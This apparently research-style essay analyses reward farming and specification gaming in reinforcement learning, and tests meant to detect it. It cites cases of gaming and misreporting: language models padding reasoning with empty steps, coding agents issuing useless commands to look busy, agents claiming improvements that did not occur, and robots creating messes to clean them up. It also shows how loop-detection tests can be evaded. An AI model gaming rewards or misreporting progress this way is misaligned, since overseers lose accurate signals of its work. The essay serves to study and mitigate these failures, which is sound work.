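The stepwise baseline can also measure benefit, by comparing the floor after each step with what it would have been if the robot had done nothing on that step. The sweeper scores 0 when dust falls from the shaft, because the dust would have fallen anyway, and 10 for sweeping it up. The dumper scores −10 for tipping out its bin and 10 for sweeping. The totals are 10 an hour for the sweeper and 0 for the dumper, the same as under the inaction baseline.

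If used as a reward signal, this score would reward upkeep because it leaves out the loss that the robot did not cause. A plain difference of potentials cannot reward upkeep.

The dumper's net score is zero only if the penalty for making the mess equals the reward for cleaning it up. When it starts sweeping, the dust is already on the floor and an idle robot would leave it there, so the sweeping earns full credit. If the designer deducted only 5 for tipping out the bin, the dumper would gain 5 on every round. If the designer counted only improvements, it would gain 10. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) uses a definition of harm under which a decision harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Under that definition, the tipping does harm and the sweeping does good, so both must be counted to show that the dumper achieves nothing overall.

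The penalty can miss a mess that appears some time after the action that caused it. Suppose the dumper makes a small hole in its bin, so that the dust trickles out over the next hour. The floor is still clean just after it makes the hole, so that step is not penalized. Later the dust trickles out whether or not the robot acts, so no later step is penalized either. The robot then sweeps up the dust for full credit.

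Krakovna and colleagues handle delays with inaction rollouts. They use a model of the environment to predict what would follow from both the actual state and the baseline state if the agent did nothing from then on, and they compute the penalty by comparing the two futures. The dumper would then incur a penalty of 10 as soon as it made the hole.

Rollouts do not solve every problem with delays. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. After that, the baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent does not reduce its penalty by closing the door behind it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend in this later paper a baseline of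 inaction from the beginning, in which the vase stays intact.

That recommendation brings back offsetting, which is desirable in the door example but undesirable in the conveyor belt example. They suggest rewarding the agent in every state where the task is complete, for instance whenever the vase is safe. Lindner and colleagues object that such an agent has a reason to avoid being switched off after it finishes, and that many tasks have no point of completion. They propose a causal graph, a map of which events bring about which others. The agent would leave alone whatever follows from its goal and could undo its other effects. Extending this to tasks without a goal state, such as keeping a floor clean, is an open problem.

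An exact charge is possible when the designer knows every way to cheat. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a small environment in which a robot can carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug. The visible reward comes from a sensor that counts cells that look clean. Osei charges the robot 1 for each patch of dirt that it covers and 1 if it is still carrying dirt at the end. Over a whole run, the gain in the sensor's count is then exactly

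dirt delivered to the bin + charges.

A robot trained on the sensor alone covered two patches of dirt and delivered none. A robot trained with each penalty doubled covered none and delivered two out of four. The second robot also learned from demonstrations of proper cleaning, so the penalties may not account for all of the improvement. The equation holds because dirt in this environment can only end up in the bin, under a rug or in the robot's grip. In a real building, a designer would struggle to list every way a robot could make a mess.

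### Keeping a system fragile

An agent can farm reward without making a mess by arranging things so that a mess would follow if it stopped acting. Suppose the dumper holds its bin over the floor with a motorised arm that lets go when the robot does nothing. Under the stepwise baseline without rollouts, the dumper scores 10 for every minute it holds on, or 600 an hour without moving, because an idle robot would have dropped the bin.

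Rollouts remove this credit, because a robot that becomes idle a minute later also drops the bin. But Lindner and colleagues point out that when a rollout assumes inaction after the current step, an agent that jumps has no chance to plan its landing. Similarly, a robot that lifts its bin for a good reason would be penalized for a spill it was never going to cause.

Comparing with inaction from the start of the loop works only if that start is early enough. If the bin is already in the air, the idle robot drops it, so holding it for an hour counts as a benefit of 10. If the comparison starts before the dumper lifted the bin, the benefit is zero. The comparison may need to start months earlier, since a robot might have damaged a ceiling then and been sweeping up the plaster ever since. The safest starting point is before the robot had any influence, but this requires predicting months of events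 that never happened.

Some systems have no such moment, because they were fragile before the agent took over. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that takes control of a moving car from a human driver. Doing nothing on a motorway probably means a crash, so almost any driving looks beneficial by comparison. In the 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues note that on a winding road the stepwise baseline would not penalise an agent for spilling coffee in the car, because doing nothing would have led to a crash that spilled it anyway. Amodei and colleagues make a similar point about a robot carrying a heavy box, for which stopping suddenly is not a passive action.

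They suggest replacing the idle agent with a policy known to be safe, even if it does the job poorly. For the car, this might mean staying in lane at a moderate speed. Designing such a policy takes expert knowledge, and Lindner and colleagues regard the choice of a safe baseline for continuous control as an open problem. With this baseline, a positive benefit shows that the agent did better than a mediocre driver, rather than only better than no driver.

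If several baselines are available, an operator could pick the one that makes the agent look best. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), on pricing the risks of AI agents, prevents this by fixing the default action in a contract, so the operator can't change it after seeing the price.

The contract also has to define "doing nothing". It could mean that the agent is present but idle, or that it was never installed. These differ whenever the agent's presence alone has an effect, as a guard may deter intruders by standing still.

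### Preventing rare events

Dust builds up predictably, but much maintenance is meant to prevent rare events. Suppose the sweeper also cleans an electrical cabinet, and each day without cleaning carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fire that would do 50,000 worth of damage. The expected benefit of cleaning is then 50 a day. On almost every day, though, there would have been no fire anyway, so comparing that day's outcome with what would have happened without cleaning shows no benefit.

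A longer record helps little. If the chance of a fire without cleaning were 1 in 1,000 a day, a whole year would still pass without one 69 percent of the time (0.999³⁶⁵). If the true chance were 1 in 100,000 a day, cleaning would be worth only 0.50 a day, and a year without a fire would be normal with or without it. A robot that earned 20 a day for cleaning would be good value at the higher risk and poor value at the lower one.

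Deciding between them requires a model of how dust causes fires, and the verdict is only as reliable as that model. The model should come from someone other than the agent or its seller, since both gain if it overestimates the danger.

In a simulated environment, the designer already has the model. The gridworlds of Leike and colleagues include a tomato garden where each watered plant has a 3 percent chance of drying out at each step. A plant left alone has a 0.97²⁰, or 54 percent, chance of still being watered after 20 steps, so an idle agent that starts with ten watered plants would have 5.4 left on average. An agent that keeps all ten watered therefore has an expected benefit of 4.6 watered plants, although the garden ends as it began.

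Researchers disagree about whether to compare with an average of this kind or with one particular course of events. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) imagine a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10 percent of the time. The agent should not interfere with the person, and it should not break the vase itself when the person doesn't. An average baseline treats the vase as one-tenth broken, so if the person breaks it, the agent receives 90 percent of the penalty for damage it didn't cause. This gives it a reason to interfere. Krakovna and colleagues would rather compare with an idle agent in a world where the same chance events occur, but they don't know how to do this outside a simulator.

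Lindner and colleagues favour comparing the probabilities of outcomes rather than single courses of events, an idea they take from a 2017 paper by Armstrong and Levinstein. In a chaotic environment, almost any action makes the course of events drift away from what it would have been, so comparing single courses of events penalises almost everything the agent does. Comparing probabilities avoids this because chance disturbances average out.

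Whether we average the daily differences or take the difference between the averages matters less for measuring benefit than for penalising side effects. Benefits can be positive or negative, so the two methods give the same result, which is 50 a day for the cabinet cleaner. They can give different results for a penalty that counts gains and losses alike, because a good day can't cancel a bad one.

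### Monitoring

A robot that reads a boiler's pressure gauge does not change the pressure. The boiler ends the day in the state it started in, which is also the state it would have reached without the robot. If the task-relevant variables describe only the boiler, even the repaired test flags every reading that earns a reward. A reading changes the information the robot has about the boiler and, if the robot reports it, what the operator knows.

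A belief state describes such knowledge by assigning a probability to every possible state of the environment, given all the observations and actions so far. Suppose the boiler has a 1 percent chance of springing a leak in any hour, and a leak continues until someone repairs it. Just after a reading that rules out a leak, the probability of one is 0. After 24 hours without a reading, it rises to 1 − 0.99²⁴, or 21 percent, and another such reading brings it back to 0. With no readings for 48 hours, it would reach 38 percent.

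The benefit of reading the gauge is that the operator knows whether there is a leak and can act on the answer. The fall from 21 percent to 0 is not itself a benefit, because reading a gauge does not make leaks less likely. In 21 percent of cases the reading reveals a leak and the probability rises to 100 percent, so the average over all possible readings is still 21 percent.

In principle, a designer can base the reward on belief states. Amodei and colleagues cite a result that there is always a reward defined on the agent's actions and observations that is equivalent to the true objective. They add that this reward is often too complicated to use because it depends on events far in the past.

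Research on persistent monitoring, the task of watching several changing places with too few sensors to watch them all at once, often uses a simpler measure. *An Optimal Control Approach for the Persistent Monitoring Problem* (2011) gives each place a single number for uncertainty. This number grows at a fixed rate A while no sensor observes the place and falls at the rate B − A while one does, but never below zero. The aim is to minimize the total uncertainty over time.

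*An Optimal Control Approach to the Persistent Monitoring Problem* (2012) includes a numerical example in which A is 0.1 and B is 3. Suppose the unit of time is a minute and a robot has just reduced the uncertainty about a gauge to zero. If it spends 29 minutes elsewhere, the uncertainty rises to 2.9. One minute of observation then brings it back to zero. The net change over the half-hour is zero, and the average uncertainty is 1.45. Without the visit, uncertainty would have reached 3, so the robot's benefit at the end of the loop is 3.

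The dumper has a counterpart in monitoring. Suppose a robot earns 1 for each unit of uncertainty that its observations remove. An honest robot spends one minute at the gauge every half-hour and removes 3 units, of which 2.9 had already built up and 0.1 would have been added during that minute. It earns 3 for a benefit of 3. A dishonest robot stays at the gauge, deletes enough of its records to raise the uncertainty to 2.9, and observes for another minute. It can do this 30 times in half an hour and earn 90. Its benefit is still 3, since the uncertainty ends at zero instead of 3. The excess of 87 is the uncertainty it created by deleting records 30 times.

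The original net-change test still fails when uncertainty is added to the variables, as it did on patrols when idleness was added. *Minimax Multi-Agent Persistent Monitoring of a Network System* (2022) reports that repeating routes can be nearly optimal in monitoring too. *A Bilevel Optimization Scheme for Persistent Monitoring* (2023) reports that an agent on the best route typically reduces the uncertainty about each target to zero before moving on, and it looks for the shortest repeating route that allows this. Every lap of such a route ends with the same uncertainty as the lap before.

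The inaction baseline can also show that a place isn't worth visiting. Some models, such as the one in *Multi-Agent Persistent Monitoring of Targets with Uncertain States* (2020), separate the changing condition of a target from the observer's uncertainty about it. Suppose a gauge's distance from its normal value halves every hour, and then a random disturbance with a variance of 3 is added. Variance measures uncertainty here, and halving a distance divides its variance by four. With no readings, the variance settles at 4, because 4/4 + 3 = 4. If the distance did not shrink, the variance would grow by 3 every hour without limit.

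Reading the first gauge can never remove more than 4 units of uncertainty, however long the robot has been away, while the benefit of reading the second keeps growing. *Optimal Minimax Mobile Sensor Scheduling Over a Network* (2020) notes that the best plan may therefore be never to observe a stable target. A robot that kept reading the first gauge might reduce uncertainty each time even though its time would be better spent at the second.

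## Reward farming that the test misses

The net-change test flags patrols, cleaning and monitoring, even though designers want that work done. It can also miss an agent that is farming reward, because the agent can pass the test if each repetition of its loop leaves a small net change in the task-relevant state.

### A boat that creeps forward

Suppose a 1,000-metre race course has 50 floating bonuses along it. Each is worth 10 points and reappears soon after a boat hits it. A boat that heads straight for the finish at 5 metres a second hits all 50 and finishes in 200 seconds with 500 points. A second boat goes round in 100-metre circles, each taking 20 seconds. Every circle earns it one bonus and brings it one metre closer to the finish, so it crosses the line after 1,000 circles with 10,000 points.

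Let the task-relevant variables be the boat's position and heading, with a tolerance of zero. Each circle ends a metre further on, so the boat never returns to its earlier values, and the test misses five and a half hours of farming. (If only position counted, the test would catch the boat whenever it crossed its own wake. A boat that swept from bank to bank, gaining a metre on each crossing, would escape even then.)

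With a tolerance of 2 metres, the test flags every circle, but it also flags boats that aren't farming reward. The fast boat covers 2 metres in 0.4 seconds, so the test flags it at every bonus unless the test ignores very short stretches. Ignoring stretches under 20 seconds would clear the fast boat, but not a third boat that heads straight for the finish against a strong current and gains only a metre every 20 seconds. The test would still flag that boat whenever it hits a bonus.

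### Reward per metre

Dividing the reward by the progress separates the two slow boats.

| Boat | Time to finish | Progress in 20 seconds | Total reward | Reward per metre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, calm water | 200 s | 100 m | 500 | 0.5 |
| Straight, strong current | 20,000 s | 1 m | 500 | 0.5 |
| Circling | 20,000 s | 1 m | 10,000 | 10 |

This measure needs a normal rate for comparison. Ten points a metre is suspicious here only because a straight run earns 0.5. On a course with a bonus at every metre, a boat that isn't farming reward could also earn 10. The measure also depends on constants in the reward. If the designer adds 1 point per second, the boat in calm water earns 0.7 a metre, the boat in the current 20.5 and the circling boat 30, which makes the two slow boats much harder to tell apart. The ratio is infinite for a loop with no net progress, so the measure handles a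 patrol round no better than the original test does.

*TGPO* (2025), a method for training agents that use websites, includes a measure of progress that doesn't depend on the reward. It divides the length of the shortest path to the goal by the sum of the steps already taken and the fewest steps remaining. For the finished race, measured in metres travelled, both straight boats score 1 and the circling one scores 0.01. Measured in seconds, the boat in the current would also score 0.01.

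### Clocks, fuel and wear

By-products such as elapsed time, burned fuel and engine wear can also keep a loop from closing when the comparison is exact.

*Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (Henaff, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) shows how badly a step counter can disrupt such comparisons. It tests NovelD, an exploration method that rewards an agent for new observations, but only the first time the agent sees each one in a run. In MiniHack, a set of tasks based on the dungeon game NetHack, every observation includes a count of the time steps so far. This makes every observation unique, so the first-visit limit has no effect, and NovelD failed completely. When NovelD compared only the agent's position, it solved a task with several rooms but failed one called Freeze. When it compared only the game's text messages, it solved Freeze but failed the task with several rooms.

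One method learns which features to compare by training a model to predict the agent's action from two consecutive observations. It worked better than earlier methods across 16 MiniHack tasks. The model tends to ignore a clock, which doesn't help it predict the action. It might not ignore fuel, though, because the amount burned can indicate what the agent did.

Fuel is a harder case because a boat that runs out won't finish, so a designer has good reason to include fuel among the task-relevant variables. But then every circle in the lagoon changes those variables, and the boat passes the test because it is wasting fuel. A signed measure, like the one used to compare cleaning robots with idle ones, would count the lost fuel against the boat.

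### Making things nobody needs

The test misses reward farming that permanently changes the state. Suppose a machine has an order for 100 brackets, earns 1 unit of reward for each bracket it makes, and makes 10,000. The stock of brackets never returns to an earlier level, so the test doesn't flag the machine. Comparing it with an idle machine doesn't help, because the 9,900 surplus brackets count as a benefit. The test works only if the state variable stops counting at 100, so that each further bracket earns reward without changing the variable.

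Documents can pile up in the same way. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) describes an agent observed in use for six weeks. At first, a rule counted new analysis as progress, and the agent passed every evaluated cycle while real-world outcomes stagnated. This changed once a separate evaluator judged the agent by those outcomes.

They then ran a controlled experiment in which an agent repeatedly changed its work. Simulated users, whom the agent couldn't access, provided the measure of success. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 56 percent of them the measured change was zero or negative. A separate judge that read the whole work and every change was also unreliable, and 44 percent of the cycles it accepted had made the work worse.

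These agents were not learning from a reward, but acceptance played a similar role. If the variables describe the text, every cycle changes them and the test flags nothing. If they describe the users' response, the test flags accepted cycles that left that response unchanged. It still misses cycles that made the response worse, because it checks only for change, not improvement.

### Rewarding agents for steps

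Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, warns that a web agent rewarded for each field it fills in will fill in fields repeatedly and never submit the form. This is offered as a general lesson, not as the result of a particular run. The task-relevant variables here are the contents of the form, so whether the test would catch such an agent depends on how it fills in the fields.

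| Behaviour | Contents of the form | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Retypes the same name in the same field | Unchanged | Flagged |
| Alternates between two spellings | Restored after two entries | Flagged |
| Types a new string every time | Never the same twice | Missed |
| Keeps adding rows and filling them in | Keep growing | Missed |
| Fills in every field once and stops | Changed once | Missed |

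The last case isn't a loop at all, although the agent has collected its reward without doing the task.

One remedy is to reward steps only if the agent completes the task, but an agent that hardly ever succeeds then has nothing to learn from. Verma therefore also recommends rewards for verified progress, which depend on whether a field contains the correct value, not on the act of typing. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) describes a similar reward for web agents. A program checks the website's records against a list of conditions, such as whether the right entry exists, and the agent earns the net increase in the weighted share of conditions met. It loses reward for actions the site rejects, and a little for every step. Refilling a field earns nothing, as with other loop-neutral rewards.

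Verma has logged runs of a coding agent, a 14-billion-parameter model that had to fix bugs in real software projects. The extra rewards depended on factors such as the number of commands it ran and the changes it produced. By step 146 the training was stable, but only about 5 percent of attempts passed any test. Verma concludes that the rewards taught the agent to look busy. The net-change test would flag repeated commands that only read files, but it would miss useless edits because they change the code.

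Comparing whole texts can't detect reward farming in written reasoning, because the text only gets longer and so always shows a net change. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model trained on maths problems. It received a reward for correct answers, plus a score from a second model for each step of its reasoning. Even empty steps received positive scores, so it learned to add steps containing only a single word or an emoji. Its accuracy fell from 24.9 to 11.2 percent, whereas training on correct answers alone raised it to 30.6 percent.

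To catch the padding, the test would need a variable for what the text has established about the problem. Someone would have to judge what had been established at every step, and the scoring model had just failed at a similar judgement.

Rewarding the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps worked better. These rewards cancel, so extra steps can't raise the total, and accuracy reached 30.7 percent. Adding an upper limit on each step's score raised it to 31.4 percent. Most of the benefit came from preventing the damage, since the step scores added less than a point to the accuracy achieved by rewarding only correct answers. A fixed penalty for each step was less reliable, because padded solutions could still get a higher total than correct ones.

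### When the test becomes a penalty

A designer might use the test during training and subtract reward whenever it flags a loop. Suppose the boat loses 100 points for every 20 seconds in which it collects a bonus and gains 1 metre or less. A boat that gains slightly more than a metre per circle avoids the penalty and can still complete almost 1,000 circles. Training will favour that boat because it earns more than one that stops circling. This can happen even if the agent doesn't know about the threshold.

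Raising the threshold reduces what the boat can gain. If b is the bonus per circle, L the length of the course and ε the threshold, a boat that keeps moving forward earns less than b × L/ε from circling. With a threshold of 20 metres, this limit is 500 points, no more than a straight run earns. But the honest boat in the current would lose 100 points at each of its 50 bonuses, or 5,000 in all. The circling boat can also avoid the penalty by gaining 21 metres while collecting a bonus, then spending the next 20 seconds going back without collecting one, so the designer has to check longer stretches as well.

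*Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) used penalties much like this to train language models to fix software bugs. The models received reward for each stage of the work, and another language model helped judge whether each stage was complete. Without the penalties, a model learned to pass these checks with commands that did nothing useful, such as printing fixed text or rereading the same files. It repeated commands 66.8 percent more often than before training.

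The model was penalised for running the same command a third time in a row, and for repeating a command within a stage when nothing had modified the environment in between. Other rules covered commands that only wait or print. The penalised behaviour almost disappeared, and the model trained with these penalties fixed 56.0 percent of the bugs in a standard benchmark, compared with 49.4 percent after equally long training without them.

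That result covers only the patterns in the rules. A model could still alter an irrelevant file between runs, or read a slightly different part of the same file each time. The rules would also penalise some intended loops. An agent that starts a long job, waits a minute, checks whether the job has finished and waits again could lose reward for both waiting and checking.

Penalties for repeated text have had mixed results. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes a model whose reward depended partly on the length of its reasoning. The model learned to lengthen its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself. A penalty for repeated phrases made the reasoning shorter and improved the results. *HAPO* (2025) tried a penalty on every repeated run of three tokens, which are words or parts of words. This shortened the answers, but accuracy fell by about 5, 8 and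 9 percent on three sets of maths problems. The suggested explanation is that the penalty was too strong. Legitimate algebra often copies most of one line into the next, so such a rule could easily penalise it.

### Penalising repeated actions

An earlier method penalised repetition whether or not it earned reward. In *Cyclophobic Reinforcement Learning*, Wagner, Arndt and colleagues (2023) penalised an agent by 1 each time it repeated an action in the same state during a run, with no limit on the total penalty. They wanted to make agents explore more systematically when rewards are rare, not to stop reward farming.

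The method worked well in visually simple environments. Trained from scratch, the agent learned much faster than rival methods in three of six MiniGrid environments, which are small grids with doors, keys and other objects. In a MiniHack river-crossing task, it was the only method compared that found a solution. It struggled where objects came in many colours, because its comparison was exact and a change of colour made a familiar situation look new. When all objects had the same colour, it learned faster than NovelD in two of the larger environments.

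In the Boat Race, the penalty would only slightly favour the intended behaviour. Clockwise laps and moving back and forth both earn 50 in 100 steps. A lap takes 8 steps before it starts repeating, so the penalty applies to the other 92 and the agent ends with −42. Moving back and forth starts repeating after 2 steps and ends with −48. The difference is 6 points however long the run lasts, so the difference per step shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer.

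On a patrol, the penalty can give a guard a reason to abandon one of the places. In the earlier example with places A, B and C, suppose each visit earns a reward of 1 and the state includes idleness. A guard who makes the full round repeats the same states, so after the first lap a penalty of 1 per move cancels the reward. A guard who shuttles between A and B never repeats a state, because the idleness of C keeps growing, and so continues to earn 1 a minute.

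### Paying each bonus once

In *ELLA*, Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh (2021) limited how often the agent could earn a bonus instead of penalising the loop. The agent had to follow instructions such as putting a red ball next to a green key, and it earned a bonus for completing simpler instructions that helped, such as going to the red ball. It could earn the bonus for each simpler instruction only once per run. They cite the circling bicycle as an example of the behaviour that this limit prevents.

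Two further rules keep the bonuses from distorting the task. If the agent succeeds, it pays the bonuses back at the last step, so a success earns the same as it would without them. If it fails, it keeps them, but they have to be small. With N simple instructions and a limit of H steps, each bonus must be less than

γᴴ × r/N,

where r is the reward for succeeding at the last possible moment. In one of their environments, H is 128, N is 36 and r is 2. Even without discounting, each bonus must then be below 0.056, so that a failed run with every bonus still earns less than the slowest success.

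Mirchandani and colleagues compared this with ordinary training in six environments, using three runs for each. The agent learned faster in four. The method helped very little where the instructions were very varied, and not at all where the simple instructions were about as hard as the full task. It needed about 15,000 examples to recognise when the agent had completed each kind of simple instruction.

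A cap of this kind would stop the boat that creeps forward, which the net-change test misses. The boat could collect each of the 50 bonuses only once, so circling could earn no more than the 500 points of a straight run and would take 100 times as long. A cap for each field would stop the web agent from refilling the form, though not from adding new rows.

A patrol needs repeated rewards. If each place gave a reward only once, a guard would earn 3 on the first round and have no reason to continue. The designer could reset this limit every three minutes. The full round would then earn 3 in each period, while shuttling between A and B would earn 2, so the better patrol would earn more. However, the visits might still be unevenly spaced. A guard who goes from A to B to C in one period and from B to C to A in the next earns 3 each time, but leaves A unvisited for five minutes.

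## How the choice of variables brings in the designer's intent

Someone who applies the net-change test has to decide which features of the state are task-relevant, and that decision often settles the result. Suppose a robot stands at a shelf that never runs out of parcels. Its job is to carry them to a bin that never fills up, and it can't take them out again. It earns a reward of 1 each time it lifts a parcel off the shelf. It can earn that reward in three ways:

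- In a delivery, it drops a parcel into the bin and walks back to the shelf.
- In a one-way trip, it drops a parcel into the bin and stays there.
- In a fumble, it lifts a parcel and puts it back on the shelf.

The table shows the results of the test, with a tolerance of zero, for four choices of variables.

| Task-relevant variables | Delivery | One-way trip | Fumble |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
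| Robot's position | Flagged | Not flagged | Flagged |
| Position and number of parcels in the bin | Not flagged | Not flagged | Flagged |
| Position, parcels in the bin and a clock | Not flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged |

Only the third choice gives the results the designer wants, and making it requires knowing that the parcels belong in the bin. If an engineer had set up the same robot to test its gripper's durability, fumbling would be the intended behavior, and the third choice would be wrong even though the states and rewards were the same.

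### Fewer variables, more flags

The flags in the table disappear one by one as the list of variables gets longer. With exact comparison, adding variables to the list can remove flags but never add any. If every variable on the longer list has the same value at the start and end of a stretch, so does every variable on the shorter list, and the reward doesn't depend on the list.

Dropping variables from the list can only add flags. The test flags every stretch that collects reward if the list is empty, and nothing if the list includes a clock. Measuring a variable more coarsely, such as by recording which room a robot is in instead of its exact position, can also only add flags.

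With a positive tolerance, whether the rule holds depends on how the distance combines the variables. If it adds up their differences, dropping a variable can only make the distance smaller, so the rule still holds. If it averages them, the rule can fail. Suppose one variable changes by 3 and four others don't change. The average is 0.6, which is within a tolerance of 1. If the four unchanged variables are dropped, the average rises to 3, which exceeds the tolerance, so the loop is no longer flagged.

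A designer has to add a variable to keep the test from flagging an intended loop, and may have to drop one to catch an exploit. These aims can conflict. Suppose a boat earns points for filling its tank at a fuel pump and also for circling beside the pump, and each circle burns a litre of fuel. The designer wants it to refuel but not to circle. To flag every circle, the test must treat 10 litres as equal to 9, 9 as equal to 8, and so on. It then treats 10 litres as equal to 1, so it also flags refuelling. To separate the two, the designer needs a rule that treats gaining fuel differently from losing it.

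### Loops that restore the whole state

For some intended loops, no list of variables works. The task-relevant variables are a function φ of the state, so if the state is the same at two moments, then

φ(sₜ) = φ(sₜ₊ₙ)

for every possible φ. The distance between identical values is zero, so the test flags the loop whenever it collects reward. Conversely, if the two states differ at all, a φ that keeps the whole state clears the loop under exact comparison. A designer can therefore clear a rewarded loop by choosing variables only if the loop leaves some trace in the state.

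A delivery leaves a parcel in the bin, but neither a lap of the Boat Race nor a guard's full round produces any net change, even if the state includes idleness. Better sensors would not help, because there is no net change to detect. A real guard does leave traces, such as worn carpet, but a guard who neglects half the building also wears out the carpet.

The designer can still add a variable that records the past, such as a lap counter that goes up by one for each clockwise lap and down by one for each anticlockwise lap. A clockwise lap then raises the counter from 0 to 1, so the test clears the lap. Moving back and forth leaves the counter unchanged, so the test still flags that movement.

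Researchers use the same device to give agents goals that depend on history. In *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, Adalat and Belardinelli (2025) describe a monitor, a small machine that reads the sequence of states and updates its own memory. They combine this memory with the environment's state into one combined state, and prove that an agent can pursue history-dependent goals optimally by looking only at the current combined state.

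A counter can keep the test from flagging an endless patrol only if it can grow forever. With finite memory, some combined state of the patrol and the counter must eventually recur. For example, if a lap counter resets to 0 after 100 laps, the test doesn't flag any single lap, but it does flag the full stretch of 100.

### A counter for any opinion

A lap counter seems like a neutral measurement. But a counter can make the test agree with anybody's opinion of any set of loops.

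Suppose a robot keeps returning to its base in the same state, which divides its record into separate rounds. Someone reviews every possible round and approves some of them, for whatever reason. A counter goes up by one at the end of each approved round and otherwise stays the same. Suppose the test includes this counter as one of its variables. An approved round changes the counter, so the test clears it. Any other round changes nothing, so the test flags it if it collects reward. Among rounds that collect reward, the test therefore clears exactly the ones that were approved.

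For the boat, someone could choose to track a counter that goes up each time the boat steps off an arrow tile and back on. The test would then not flag the exploit, but it would flag any lap in which the boat never does this. Nothing in the states or rewards shows that this counter is the wrong one. Choosing a lap counter instead requires already knowing that the boat is supposed to race.

A lap counter is arguably simpler and more natural than a long list of arbitrary approvals. Requiring counters to be simple would rule out most such lists, but it would still allow a counter for stepping back and forth, which is about as simple as a lap counter, or one that counts only anticlockwise laps.

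Leike and colleagues acknowledge that they tailored the hidden performance function in each gridworld to that environment, and that it may not carry over to other versions of the same problem. They also expect penalties for side effects to be sensitive to the choice of state variables and of how to measure the distance between states.

### Labels written by a designer

The most direct way to get the variables is to have the designer list them. Software engineers have long used such lists to find useless cycles. The program SPIN, for example, checks designs for systems with several interacting parts, such as network protocols. An engineer describes the system in the language Promela, and SPIN searches the ways the system could run.

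The engineer can attach a progress label to any statement in the description. The entry *progress* in the Promela Manual says these labels typically mark where a sequence number goes up or a receiver accepts valid data. SPIN then looks for non-progress cycles, in which the system runs forever but from some point on never passes a progress label.

In the manual's example, a process repeatedly acquires and releases a semaphore, a device that stops two processes from using the same resource at once. The label is on the release. A full cycle returns the process to its starting state, so the net-change test would find no change. SPIN accepts the cycle because the process passes the label. In effect, each label is a history counter that goes up whenever the system passes it.

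Engineers can also use labels to make SPIN ignore a cycle. The manual suggests putting a "pseudo" progress label on the loss of a message, so that SPIN doesn't report runs in which the network loses messages forever. Losing a message isn't progress in any ordinary sense, but the engineer labels it as progress because they aren't interested in that failure.

A patrol could use labels too. With a label on place C, the check would catch a guard who only shuttles between A and B, and it would clear the full round. But it would also clear a guard who visits C once an hour. Labelling all three places in one check would clear even the shuttling guard, because passing any label is enough and that guard passes two. The designer would need a separate check for each place.

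### Variables that predict the reward

An automatic method for choosing variables would seem to avoid this dependence on the designer, and research on state abstraction offers several. In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman explain that programs usually find solutions faster if they ignore irrelevant information and treat the states within a group as indistinguishable.

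Bisimulation is a standard way to form such groups. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) defines two states as bisimilar if every action gives the same immediate reward in both and leads to the same groups of states with the same probabilities. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) notes that the coarsest grouping of this kind keeps exactly the information needed to predict rewards and make decisions, and discards everything else, such as moving images in the background.

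Using bisimulation to choose the variables makes the net-change test circular, because bisimulation defines relevance by the reward, and the test is meant to find out whether the agent is exploiting a faulty reward. The parcel robot earns its reward for lifting parcels off the shelf, and the number of parcels in the bin never affects what it can earn. Bisimulation therefore discards that number, even though it is the variable the designer cares about most, and the test flags deliveries as well as fumbles.

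Bisimulation can also keep variables that matter only for farming. In CoastRunners, predicting the score requires knowing how soon each target will reappear. If the boat completes a loop in the lagoon and one target is a second closer to reappearing than at the start, the variables have changed, so the test does not flag the loop as farming.

In the Boat Race, bisimulation removes the difference between a lap and the exploit. If the moves are "clockwise" and "anticlockwise", all four corners are bisimilar, and so are all four arrow tiles. The track then shrinks to two states, and a lap becomes the exploit's two-step loop repeated four times.

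Other automatic methods have the same problem. One groups states by their Q-values, the returns the agent can expect after each action, but these still come from the suspect reward. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2006 result that bisimulation draws finer distinctions than Q-values do, so switching from bisimulation to Q-values can only add flags.

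Some methods let the agent's own behaviour determine what is relevant. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) judges a summary of the state by whether a given language-model agent still does its task as well when it sees only the summary. This is a sensible way to shorten what the agent has to read, but if the test took its variables from such a summary, the suspected agent's behaviour would determine what the test measures. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces* describes an extreme case in which a policy never reaches the rewarded part of the task. A valid summary for that policy merges the whole task into one state, which is equivalent to an empty list of variables.

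### People who mark progress

People can also judge progress directly by watching an agent work. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used such judgements to train robots. Its starting point was a common shortcut that measures progress by time. If a successful demonstration takes 40 seconds, the robot learns that the task is 25 percent complete after 10 seconds. This makes elapsed time the task-relevant variable, so measured progress can keep rising while the robot is stuck or has just dropped what it was carrying.

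Nie and colleagues collected about 100,000 recordings of real robots and kept 72,592. They marked where progress stalled, went backwards or recovered. In one recording, a robot has to put several objects into a box and spends 26.4 seconds trying to pick up a fork. They marked this as a stall because the fork stays on the table, even though the robot keeps moving.

The annotators needed to know the task to make these judgements. Under their rules, waiting is not automatically a stall if the task requires it, so a robot that stands still until a kettle boils may be doing its job. A failed attempt to grasp an object is a step backwards only if the robot already had hold of it. The intent comes from whoever wrote the robot's instructions and from how the annotators understood them.

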